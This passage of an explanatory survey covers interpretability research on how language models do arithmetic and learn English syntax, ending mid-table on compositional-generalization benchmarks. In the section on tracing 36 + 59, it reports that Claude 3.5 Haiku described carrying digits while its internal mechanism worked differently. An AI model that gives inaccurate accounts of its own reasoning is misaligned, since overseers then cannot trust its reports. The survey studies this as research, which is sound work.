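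Proofs of this general kind exist for simpler networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves minimum accuracies for small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, and shows that its methods work across 151 training runs. A better understanding of the mechanism led to shorter proofs and tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was small errors that followed no pattern and built up through the network.

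Proofs also expose gaps in explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses proofs to test explanations of networks trained on a family of operations that includes modular addition, and argues that earlier accounts did not fully explain how these networks behave. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) checks Nanda's account against a set of formal conditions. The account meets them, but some results indicate that it also misses part of what the network does.

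We can therefore predict what some trained networks will do on untested inputs, and for a few small ones we can prove how often they will be right. Each proof needs an exact definition of the right answer for every possible input, which exists for arithmetic but not for most of the tasks people give to language models.

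## Arithmetic in large language models

Nanda's and Quirke's networks learned only arithmetic. A large language model learns it while learning to predict all kinds of text, so it could have picked up an exact procedure, a bag of heuristics or a mixture. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, answering immediately, on problems whose numbers each fit in one token. Meta's Llama 3 models, for example, have a separate token for every whole number up to 999. Researchers have proposed several accounts of how these models do arithmetic, but *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding as an open problem.

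### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used prompts that the models answered correctly, such as "226 − 68 =". To find the components that mattered, they patched in activations from a prompt with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed.

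In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. When everything outside this circuit was replaced with average activations, the model kept 96% of its performance on average, measured by how close the right answer's score came to the highest score. Within the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, or roughly 1.5% of the neurons in each layer.

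To find out what these neurons do, the researchers compared the inputs that activate each one with a list of simple patterns, such as "the first number is even". They counted a neuron as a heuristic if the overlap was above 60%, and 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation met this threshold. For 226 − 68, neurons that respond to results between 150 and 180 fire, along with others such as those that respond to an even first number. Some neurons raise the scores of suitable answers directly, while others pass a feature of one number on to later layers.

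Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts that fit it by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell less. Accuracy on the matching prompts didn't fall further partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer, and partly because some neurons don't fire on every prompt that fits their description.

The researchers also compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones matched more heuristics on average, not fewer as the researchers had expected. But the neurons supported the right answer slightly more strongly on the prompts the model got right. The model therefore seems to have enough heuristics, but some of them fire too weakly or add too little to the right answer's score. This difference in support is small, so it doesn't help much in predicting which sums the model will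 get wrong.

Nanda's network memorized first and switched to an algorithm later. Nikankin and colleagues found no such switch in Pythia-6.9B. Heuristics already produced most of its correct answers at the earliest checkpoint where the model did arithmetic well, and these heuristics kept developing gradually afterward.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found what looks much more like an algorithm. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

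In all three models, the activations for a number a are close to C · B(a), where C is a matrix fitted to the model and B(a) is a list of nine numbers. The list contains a itself, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine-sine pair gives a position on a circle, and the position repeats every T numbers. Together with the steadily growing a, the pairs trace a generalized helix, like the coils of a spring.

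Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating these circles, like the clock method in small networks trained on modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles would be:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
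| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

As in Nanda's network, a single circle with this many numbers leaves neighbouring answers too close together, and the other circles help separate them.

The researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by patching in the fitted helix in place of the real activation for the first number. At the most effective layer, the real activation raised the right answer's score by 8.34, the helix raised it by 7.21, and a nine-dimensional summary that assumed no particular shape raised it by 6.13. Further patching suggested that MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum and that later MLPs turn it into an answer.

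Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helices for the two numbers and for their sum, but could not isolate the rotation that would produce the sum's helix from the other two. The sum's helix also explained less of the behaviour of Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. They accept that the clock may be one of several methods a model uses.

### Tracing 36 + 59 in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a more readable substitute for its MLPs, made of 30 million features that often respond to recognizable properties of the text. They then traced which features influenced one another on a given prompt and checked the result by changing features in the original model.

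The researchers found that the model solved 36 + 59 by the estimate-and-last-digit method, using two parallel paths. One combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and produced a sum near 92. The other combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and produced a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But when they traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Asking a model how it works is therefore a poor way to find out its mechanism.

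The feature for endings 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one case, the model was predicting the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is the volume number plus 1959, so the answer is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Part of the adding mechanism therefore also works in a context that looks nothing like "36 + 59 =".

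The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and these examples are among those successes. Even on those prompts, it captured only a small part of what the model does. We can't tell from it whether Claude adds every pair of two-digit numbers this way.

### One mechanism at several levels

Much of the conflict between these accounts is over how to describe the same neurons. Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron that favours answers ending in 5 a heuristic, while for Kantamneni and Tegmark it responds to a position on the circle with period 10. In Lindsey's account, it would belong to the last-digit path. A neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 can likewise be described as giving a rough estimate.

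*Arithmetic in the Wild* identifies 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B relies on for addition, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. Removing them cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. Each of the 28 fires at regular intervals as the sum increases, and they fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

The group with period 2 has two neurons. One responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. Each is a simple heuristic, and together they place the sum on the circle with period 2. Removing both made the model give more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. The larger groups work similarly. Each neuron pushes the activations in its own direction, and the combined push points to the sum's position on the circle. A bag of heuristics can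 therefore produce the positions Kantamneni and Tegmark describe.

It's still unclear how the model combines the two numbers. The clock method has to multiply a value from one number by a value from the other. Neurons in Llama can do this because each one multiplies two separately weighted sums of its inputs. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons used one number in the first sum and the other in the second. On plain addition, all 28 mixed both numbers in both sums, which is harder to match to the trigonometric formula.

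Whether the whole mechanism counts as an algorithm depends on where it is exact. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. When the researchers copied the model's internal sum from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model usually favoured 14 but sometimes gave 114. They suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in month questions because those questions never require them. Larger sums require something besides the circles, such as the part of the helix that grows steadily with the number.

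### Months, word problems and code

The month questions also test whether a model reuses its adding mechanism when the surface form changes. Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 in ordinary base 10 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Although it arranges the months in a circle, it does not add on that circle as small networks do in modular addition. When the researchers copied the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a month question, the model answered "February", as expected. Across all such swaps, it gave the month matching the copied sum about as often as it normally answers month questions correctly.

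The two steps help explain the model's mistakes. For periods of up to a year, the model got 82% of month questions right, and most errors came when the answer fell in the following year. The researchers took questions that the model had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", and copied its internal sums into addition prompts. The model then gave the correct sum (30 for the October question) in 63% of trials, so the addition had often worked and the error came from the conversion to a month.

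In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic written as digits, word problems and Python code. They listed the most important late-layer neurons for each format and kept those on all three lists. For addition and subtraction, 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough to preserve almost all the performance of the later MLPs.

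The researchers then looked for calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from its state. The repair rate is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the copied activations come from a run in which the model had already computed the answer. The repairs show that the shared neurons can deliver a correct answer in either format, but not why they failed to compute it in one of them. The neurons' roles were also only roughly constant across formats. Only 30.6% of the neurons had identical heuristic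 labels in all three, although the labels in two formats overlapped by 75% on average.

### Carries as noisy estimates

Longer numbers take up several tokens, so large models face the same problem with carries as Quirke's small ones. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this problem in Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. They gave it 10,000 problems, each asking for the sum of three 10-digit numbers.

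They define a column's "carry potential", Φ, as the sum of the digits in the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the sum of the digits in the column after that divided by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The correct carry is the whole-number part, 1.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds the estimate down. If δ is the fractional part of Φ and σ the typical size of the error, the chance of a wrong carry is

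Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The best fit was σ ≈ 0.05. With this value, an error is almost impossible at Φ = 1.51. The chance is about 2% at Φ = 0.9 and 34% at Φ = 0.98, where a slight overestimate produces a carry that shouldn't be there. The curve fitted the observed rate of off-by-one errors well, with an R² of 0.80.

Two further experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers pushed the activations along the direction that seemed to represent the carry, which could change an answer digit from 4 to 5 or back. Cases close to a threshold needed a smaller push. In the second, they built a correction method that reads the column sum and the carry from the model's activations. It got 86.7% of digits right on its own, 90.5% when given the true column sum, and 96.0% when given the true carry, so most of the errors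 come from the carry.

Quirke's networks mark a column as uncertain and then resolve it exactly. A model that estimates Φ can't resolve such columns reliably, because a long run of columns that each add up to 9 gives a value like 0.999, which the model must distinguish from 1 to answer correctly.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, had much less success in controlling carries. The study tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with published checkpoints from several stages of training, on two- to six-digit sums. Probes could read the carries from the model's activations while it worked through a sum in writing. Dalton then tried to change one carry in cases where this should alter only one digit of the answer.

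Swaps found by distributed alignment search gave the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 test pairs at an early checkpoint and 12.5% in the final model. Direct activation patching never gave the predicted answer. Under Cao and Wang's protocol, these carries would be "Present-only" at best. But Dalton warns against concluding that the model doesn't use them. The model may spread them over many components or store them nonlinearly, or the interventions may have been in the wrong place.

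The two studies don't contradict each other. Wen's model wrote its answers directly, and the researchers checked whether one digit changed. Dalton's model wrote out its steps, and the whole answer had to match the prediction. The second test is much stricter, and an account of addition as carrying from column to column should eventually pass it.

### Shortcuts in multiplication

Multiplication is harder to do with simple rules, because some digits of the answer depend on many digits of the numbers being multiplied. The last digit of 1,234 × 5,678 depends only on the 4 and the 8, and the leading digits of the two numbers almost determine the first digit of the answer. A middle digit depends on the products of several pairs of digits and on the carries from the columns to its right.

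Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, measured how well a few input digits can predict each digit of the answer. Language models quickly learned the first and last digits, where such shortcuts work better, and struggled with the middle ones. They learned rules involving more digits only later in training. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models learn a series of increasingly complex shortcuts rather than the multiplication algorithm.

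But transformers can learn a more orderly method. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examines the inner workings of a model that had learned multi-digit multiplication and compares it with a model that had failed after standard training. According to the University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, the successful model stores the products of pairs of digits and later retrieves the ones it needs for each digit of the answer. The standard model never develops this structure. The shortcuts that Deng and colleagues found therefore result at least partly from how the models were trained.

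### Adding numbers with up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested larger commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only their outputs. They gave every model 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Some of these models can reason in hidden text before replying, so the results may not reflect direct answers.

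Every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Even that version made mistakes when it didn't use the code or copied the result wrongly. Two kinds of error accounted for most of the failures:

- In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. The correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006.
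- In a close carry error, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10.

| Model | Errors of these two kinds | More common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | Misalignment |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Close carry |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Misalignment |

We would expect a noisy estimate of Φ to produce close carry errors. When two numbers are added, a column sum of 9 puts Φ between 0.9 and 1.1, and a column sum of 10 puts it between 1.0 and 1.2. Both ranges are close to the threshold at 1. A column sum of 5 puts Φ between 0.5 and 0.7, well below the threshold. Nobody has shown that the commercial models estimate Φ this way, but their errors occur where Wen's formula predicts.

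These errors also seem to be largely independent, so the formula (1 − p)^n applies, where n is now the number of close carries instead of the number of steps. Bie and colleagues took problems with exactly 15 close carries, estimated p for each model, and predicted how many carries the model would get right before its first mistake. The predictions often nearly matched the results, especially for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Several models did better than predicted on the last close carry.

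GPT-5's misalignment errors follow a different pattern. It was significantly more accurate when the number of digits in the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so 123456 becomes 123 and 456, while 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The leftover group seems to make it harder to line up the two numbers. As a result, GPT-5 can be more accurate on a longer sum than on a shorter one, which would be strange if it were doing column addition.

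### Newer models

Later generations of models do better at arithmetic. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, includes multiplications up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025, no model had solved the hardest problem, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 have since each got all 35 answers right. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, however, got only 10 right.

It is therefore wrong to say that language models can't multiply large numbers. But 35 answers are too few to reveal rare errors, and we can't tell from them whether the models calculated directly or worked through the steps first. The studies of neurons and helices are about older or much smaller models, and a newer model may have the same mechanism with less noise, or a different one.

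### Forecasting errors without a textbook algorithm

We can predict some of these errors before running the model. To judge how risky a long sum is for Claude Opus 4.1, we count the columns that add up to 9 or 10. If each had a 2% chance of causing an error, a sum with 15 of them would avoid such errors 74% of the time, and a sum of the same length with none would be much safer. For GPT-5, we would also check whether the length is a multiple of three. Anyone relying on these models could send the risky sums to a calculator.

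We can predict a model's errors even if it doesn't follow the school method, and without a complete account of its neurons. Bie and colleagues found their regularities from outputs alone. Nikankin and colleagues knew far more about how Llama3-8B works internally, but counting the heuristics that matched a prompt would have misidentified which sums were risky. Wen's account predicts errors better because it identifies the quantity that the model estimates badly, and we can calculate that quantity for any sum.

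We have to fit the forecasts to each model, because the values of p and σ come from its past errors. The value σ ≈ 0.05 describes Qwen3-4B on one kind of problem, and a new version or a different tokenizer could change the pattern. Arithmetic also makes forecasting unusually easy, because we can count the difficult columns in any sum before giving it to the model. For most other tasks, we would first have to discover what makes an input difficult for the model.

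## Syntax: when the training data fit more than one rule

Many constructions in English grammar have a correct rule and a simpler one that gives the same result on most sentences, and linguists have already worked out where the two give different results. Researchers can therefore train a network only on sentences where the rules agree, then test it on sentences where they differ. They used this design on English questions years before Li and colleagues applied it to brackets.

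### Two rules for forming a question

English speakers turn a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "is" or "can") to the front. One possible rule is to move the first auxiliary in the sentence, but the correct rule is to move the auxiliary of the main clause.

| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main clause's auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| The dog can chase the cat that is sleeping. | Can the dog chase the cat that is sleeping? | Can the dog chase the cat that is sleeping? |
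| The dog that is sleeping can bark. | Is the dog that sleeping can bark? | Can the dog that is sleeping bark? |

Researchers call the first rule linear, because it depends only on the order of the words, and the second hierarchical, because it depends on which clause is inside which. Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions like the one in the second row, yet all learn the hierarchical rule. He concluded that people are born preferring rules based on structure. Critics have disputed how rare such questions are, but researchers can remove all of them from a neural network's training data.

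### Early results: only networks built around trees

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) did this in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* with a vocabulary of 75 words. Most of their networks were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time and updated a running summary. Transformers have since largely replaced recurrent networks, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers also tried networks that combined words phrase by phrase, following a grammatical tree that the researchers supplied.

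A second task was to put a sentence into the present tense. In "The dog near the cats barked", the verb should become "barks", to agree with "dog", but a network that matches the verb to the nearest noun will write "bark". Again, the training sentences fitted both rules. The table shows how some of the networks did on sentences where the rules give different answers. Each result is the median of 100 training runs.

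| Network | Questions: follows the hierarchical rule | Tense: follows the hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (GRU), no attention | 1% | 4% |
| Recurrent (GRU), attention based on position | 78% | 0% |
| The first network, with brackets marking the phrases in its input | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-based, with correct trees | 99% | 94% |
| Tree-based, with the same branching pattern for every sentence | 5% | 7% |

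Only the network with correct trees followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. Its design also allowed the linear rule, which it learned equally well when the training data required it. One type of recurrent network followed the hierarchical rule for questions anywhere from 17% to 90% of the time, depending only on its randomly chosen starting weights and order of training examples.

McCoy and colleagues concluded that a network may need syntactic structure in its design to generalize as people do, at least when it learns from text alone. Early studies of transformers seemed to support this, with accuracies below 20% on the same kind of test.

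### The right rule can arrive late

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) traced these failures partly to the earlier studies' decision to stop training once accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levelled off. At that point, Murty's transformers averaged below 40% on the new questions and below 50% on the new tense sentences. With much longer training, the averages over ten runs rose to roughly 90% and 80%.

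This resembles grokking, but an ordinary test would never reveal it, because both rules do equally well on familiar sentences.

Murty and colleagues trained transformers with two to ten layers and found that those of intermediate depth learned the hierarchical rule most often. To find out why, they measured how closely each network's internal computation could be approximated by combining words into phrases along a tree. In all the networks, the best-fitting trees came to resemble the correct grammatical ones. But the networks that generalized best were the ones whose computation was closest to tree-structured, whatever the tree. A researcher who looked only at the shape of the trees could have concluded that the failing networks had learned the right grammar.

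### How the mix of sentences decides the rule

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) asked which training sentences lead a transformer to the hierarchical rule. Their models had to form questions and also repeat some statements unchanged. The questions always fitted both rules, but the statements could contain clauses in the middle of other clauses (centre embedding).

In "The dogs chase the cats that sleep", the nearest noun before each verb is its subject. In "The dogs that chase the cat sleep", the nearest noun before "sleep" is "cat", but the subject is "dogs". A model that learns to predict such sentences word by word can't rely on the nearest noun to find a verb's subject.

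Qin and colleagues trained 50 models on each mix of data, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. Every model scored 100% on familiar questions. None of the 50 models trained without centre-embedded statements learned the hierarchical rule, but most did when all the statements were centre-embedded. The models therefore learned how to form questions partly from the statements.

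Mixed data made the outcome less predictable. The researchers tested each model every 2,000 training steps on questions where the rules disagree. Some runs stabilized at about 100% or 0% accuracy, having adopted one rule or the other. Other runs kept swinging between high and low accuracy. An average over runs can therefore be misleading. If half the runs score 100% and half score 0%, the average is 50%, even though no run scored 50%.

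The variety of sentence structures also affected stability. With fewer than five different structures among 50,000 centre-embedded statements, the models applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen but not to others. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with at least 50, the models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. But when 99% of the statements had no centre embedding, greater variety in the remaining 1% made models settle on the linear rule.

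Qin and colleagues think competition between the two kinds of sentence also explains the late change that Murty found. If all the data favour one rule, a model learns that rule without a long delay.

### One hundred versions of BERT

These experiments use tiny artificial languages, but McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found similar variation with ordinary English. They took BERT, an early language model already trained on a large amount of text, and trained it further on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). They did this 100 times with the same examples, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small final classifier.

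On the standard test, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose three heuristics:

| Heuristic | Example where it wrongly answers "yes, it follows" |
|---|---|
| Word overlap: a sentence follows if all its words appear in the first one | "The doctor visited the lawyer", so "The lawyer visited the doctor" |
| Subsequence: any unbroken run of words follows | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" |
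| Constituent: any complete phrase or clause follows | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" |

Random guessing would score 50% on HANS. When the second sentence swapped subject and object, as in the first example, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. On word-overlap examples with a prepositional phrase, it ranged from 4% to 76%. Other results were consistently bad. For example, no version scored above 4% on pairs such as "The student was stopped by the doctor" and "The student stopped the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

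Later work suggests that the better and worse versions had learned different kinds of solution. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and others found that the two groups occupy separate low-loss regions in the space of possible weights. Weights in either region fit the training data about equally well, so minimizing the loss does little to move a run out of the region it has reached.

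BERT is an old model, but inference models still have trouble with small changes. *MERGE* (2025) tested models on minimally altered versions of existing questions. Most scored below their original accuracy when a question counted as correct only if the model also answered more than about half of its altered versions correctly.

### Subject-verb agreement inside a language model

General language models train on far more varied text, so we can't assume that they learn the same shortcuts. Researchers have examined several of them directly, mostly from the Pythia family, whose developers published copies of each model saved at many points in training.

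In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied pairs such as "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are". They counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred the right verb in both sentences. Across ten versions of a 410-million-parameter model trained with different seeds, median accuracy reached 96.9% by step 2,000 of 143,000 and was 91.7% at the end of training.

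The mechanism kept changing even while this behaviour stayed fairly steady. In most runs, fewer and fewer neurons were needed to control the choice of verb. In a larger model with a billion parameters, two attention heads in layer 15 at first carried the subject's number (singular or plural) to the position just before the verb. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. None of the ten smaller models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

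In the final version of the larger model, Yao and colleagues isolated a circuit of one attention head and 18 neurons. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and eight where the model predicts the verb. When the researchers copied in the circuit's activations from the other sentence of a pair, the model's preference moved 83% of the way to the other verb form. The figure was 82% for sentences from Wikipedia, so the circuit works beyond the artificial sentences used to find it. But it failed when the researchers added an adverb to the end of the test sentences.

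This model therefore uses the subject's number and doesn't just copy the number of the nearest noun. But the nearest noun still seems to matter. The final model made its errors in sentences where another noun differed in number from the subject, as in "The key to the cabinets", and people make the same kind of mistake.

### Questions, relative clauses and missing objects

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes before the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. Many English constructions have fillers and gaps, including relative clauses and sentences such as "It was the boy that the man liked". A model with a general rule should use the same mechanism for all of them.

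Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested this on seven constructions. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in the activations that encodes whether a sentence has a filler. Copying this signal from a sentence with a filler into "I know that the man liked" should make the model predict the end of the sentence instead of "him". Directions found with six constructions also worked on the seventh, much better than on control sentences without fillers and gaps.

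The transfer was weaker when one filler was a person and the other a thing, even within a single construction. The usual grammatical rule doesn't distinguish people from things, so the mechanism seems partly tied to particular kinds of word.

Distributed alignment search can also find patterns that don't carry over to new sentences. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found that the method's results changed substantially on new vocabulary and sentence templates. Plain activation patching, which involves no training, gave consistent results. It also showed that the same few attention heads mattered in all seven constructions, which supports the paper's main finding.

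Kumon and Yanaka then amplified three of these heads in a Pythia model. The model became better, or no worse, at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences on nearly all of their filler-gap tests. It also did better on HANS, so the heads seem to help with sentence structure more generally.

They found no shared mechanism for words such as "any" and "ever", which are grammatical only in certain contexts. "No student has ever left" is fine, but "The student has ever left" isn't. The important components differed between negation, conditionals and other contexts that allow these words. So evidence that a model has a general mechanism for one part of grammar doesn't show that it has one for another.

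### Sentences with two possible readings

Garden-path sentences first suggest one structure and then turn out to have another. Most people who read "After the politician signed the bill" take "the bill" as the thing signed and expect a comma. If the next word is "was", they have to reinterpret "the bill" as the subject of a new clause.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, searched a small Pythia model for features that affect which continuation it prefers. Some of these features respond to subjects, objects or the ends of clauses. Switching the subject features on and the object features off, and adjusting the end-of-clause features, changed the model's preference from the comma to "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

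Surface cues also influenced the choice. One feature responds only to the word "the", which should not favour either reading. Features for both readings were often active at once, so the model had not fully selected one. The circuits were also incomplete. A score of 1 would mean that a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, but they scored 0.20 for one type of sentence and 3.48 for the other.

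Hanna and Mueller also asked Gemma-2-2b, a larger model from Google, questions about complete garden-path sentences. For "The boy fed the chicken smiled", which means that the boy who was given the chicken smiled, they might ask whether the boy fed the chicken. The model got 83% of questions right for one sentence type and 71% for another. But it hardly used the syntactic features that had guided its choice of the next word. At most 0.2% of the features in the two circuits overlapped, and many of the strongest features for the questions favoured "Yes" or "No". A model can therefore use syntax to continue a sentence and rely mostly on something else to answer a question about it.

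### Deeper nesting

There is less evidence on deeper nesting, because most of these experiments use sentences with few clauses. Boguraev and colleagues took directions found in one-clause sentences and applied them to sentences with a second clause inside the first, such as "I know who the woman said that the man liked". The effect was strong until the first verb, where the two kinds of sentence start to differ. It then fell sharply and partly recovered by the last verb. If the model handled every clause the same way, we would expect better transfer.

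Amplifying Kumon and Yanaka's three heads also didn't noticeably improve performance on centre-embedded sentences. Murty's transformers did learn to close brackets in unfamiliar arrangements, but the training and test strings both had at most ten levels of nesting. Murty and colleagues point out that transformers can't handle unlimited nesting, so their accuracy must drop at some depth. These experiments don't show at what depth that happens in a large language model, or whether accuracy falls gradually or all at once.

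### Does natural text remove the ambiguity?

One possible reply is that researchers created the ambiguity by removing the sentences that would have resolved it. Ordinary text contains many sentences that fit only the correct rule, so a model trained on enough of it should find that rule.

Qin's results partly support this reply, since centre-embedded statements were enough to teach a rule about questions. Kumon and Yanaka also found that a model learned a rare construction more slowly than a common one, but eventually used the same attention heads for both. In a sample of English, questions inside other sentences were about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts, such as "What the boss wanted was a rest". The mechanism for the embedded questions was close to its final strength by training step 4,000, while the mechanism for pseudo-clefts was still developing at step 10,000.

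The amount of training text also matters. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) studied a model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by age 12. The model seemed to develop a shared filler-gap mechanism, but the mechanism varied with the particular words. It also needed far more text than children do, since they show some sensitivity to fillers and gaps at around 18 months.

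The 100 versions of BERT are the best evidence against the reply. They all started from the same model, trained on natural text, and were then trained further on natural sentences that nobody had selected to be ambiguous. They still differed by up to 72 percentage points on one type of sentence. Even when the text contains evidence for the right rule, a network may not apply that rule to a new task. When McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained a recurrent network on both questions and tense, clear evidence for the hierarchical rule in one task usually did little to make the network follow it in the other.

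Natural text therefore probably gives a model enough evidence to identify the rules it needs constantly, such as agreement with a nearby subject, but is less likely to do so for rules that matter only in rare sentences. Developers can also reintroduce the ambiguity by training a good general model on a narrower task, as happened with BERT.

### From one training run to the next

A developer who retrains a model with a new random seed can get the same test score but a different learned rule. Checking a few earlier runs gives only weak protection against this. If each run has a 20% chance of learning the wrong rule, five independent runs will all learn the right one 33% of the time, leaving the developer with no warning that the sixth might fail.

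Evidence about the mechanism can also become outdated during a single training run. Someone monitoring agreement in Yao's larger model through the two heads in layer 15 would have been looking in the wrong place later in training, even though the model's answers had hardly changed. Researchers therefore need to test the final model itself on sentences where the rules give different answers. If they don't know what the competing rules are, they have to look for signs of them inside that model, as Li and colleagues did with the attention patterns of their bracket networks.

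## Benchmarks of compositional generalization: what counts as a new combination

The syntax experiments each compared rules that linguists already knew. Benchmarks of compositional generalization test more cases, because their designers withhold many combinations of familiar parts from training and check whether a network can work them out. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state the usual condition that no combination may occur in both the training and test data, but every part and rule in the test data must also occur in training. An unfamiliar word or rule therefore can't explain a failure. A success is harder to interpret, because a combination can meet this condition without requiring anything new of the network.

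### Two benchmarks and their early results

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a benchmark in which networks translate commands into sequences of actions. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands. In *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020), networks translate English sentences into logical formulas.

| Benchmark | In training | In the test | Correct answer to the test item |
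|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | "jump" gives JUMP, and "run twice" gives RUN RUN | "jump twice" | JUMP JUMP |
| COGS | "A hedgehog ate the cake" | "The baby liked the hedgehog" | A formula with the baby as the one who likes and the hedgehog as the thing liked |

In slightly simplified form, the formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake" is cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄). The numbers are word positions, counting from zero, so the hedgehog (word 1) eats and the cake (word 4) is eaten. The training sentences contain "hedgehog" only as a subject, so a network that handles it as an object shows some of what Hadley called strong systematicity.

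Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent network on SCAN and divided the commands between training and test in four ways:

| Test | What is new | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
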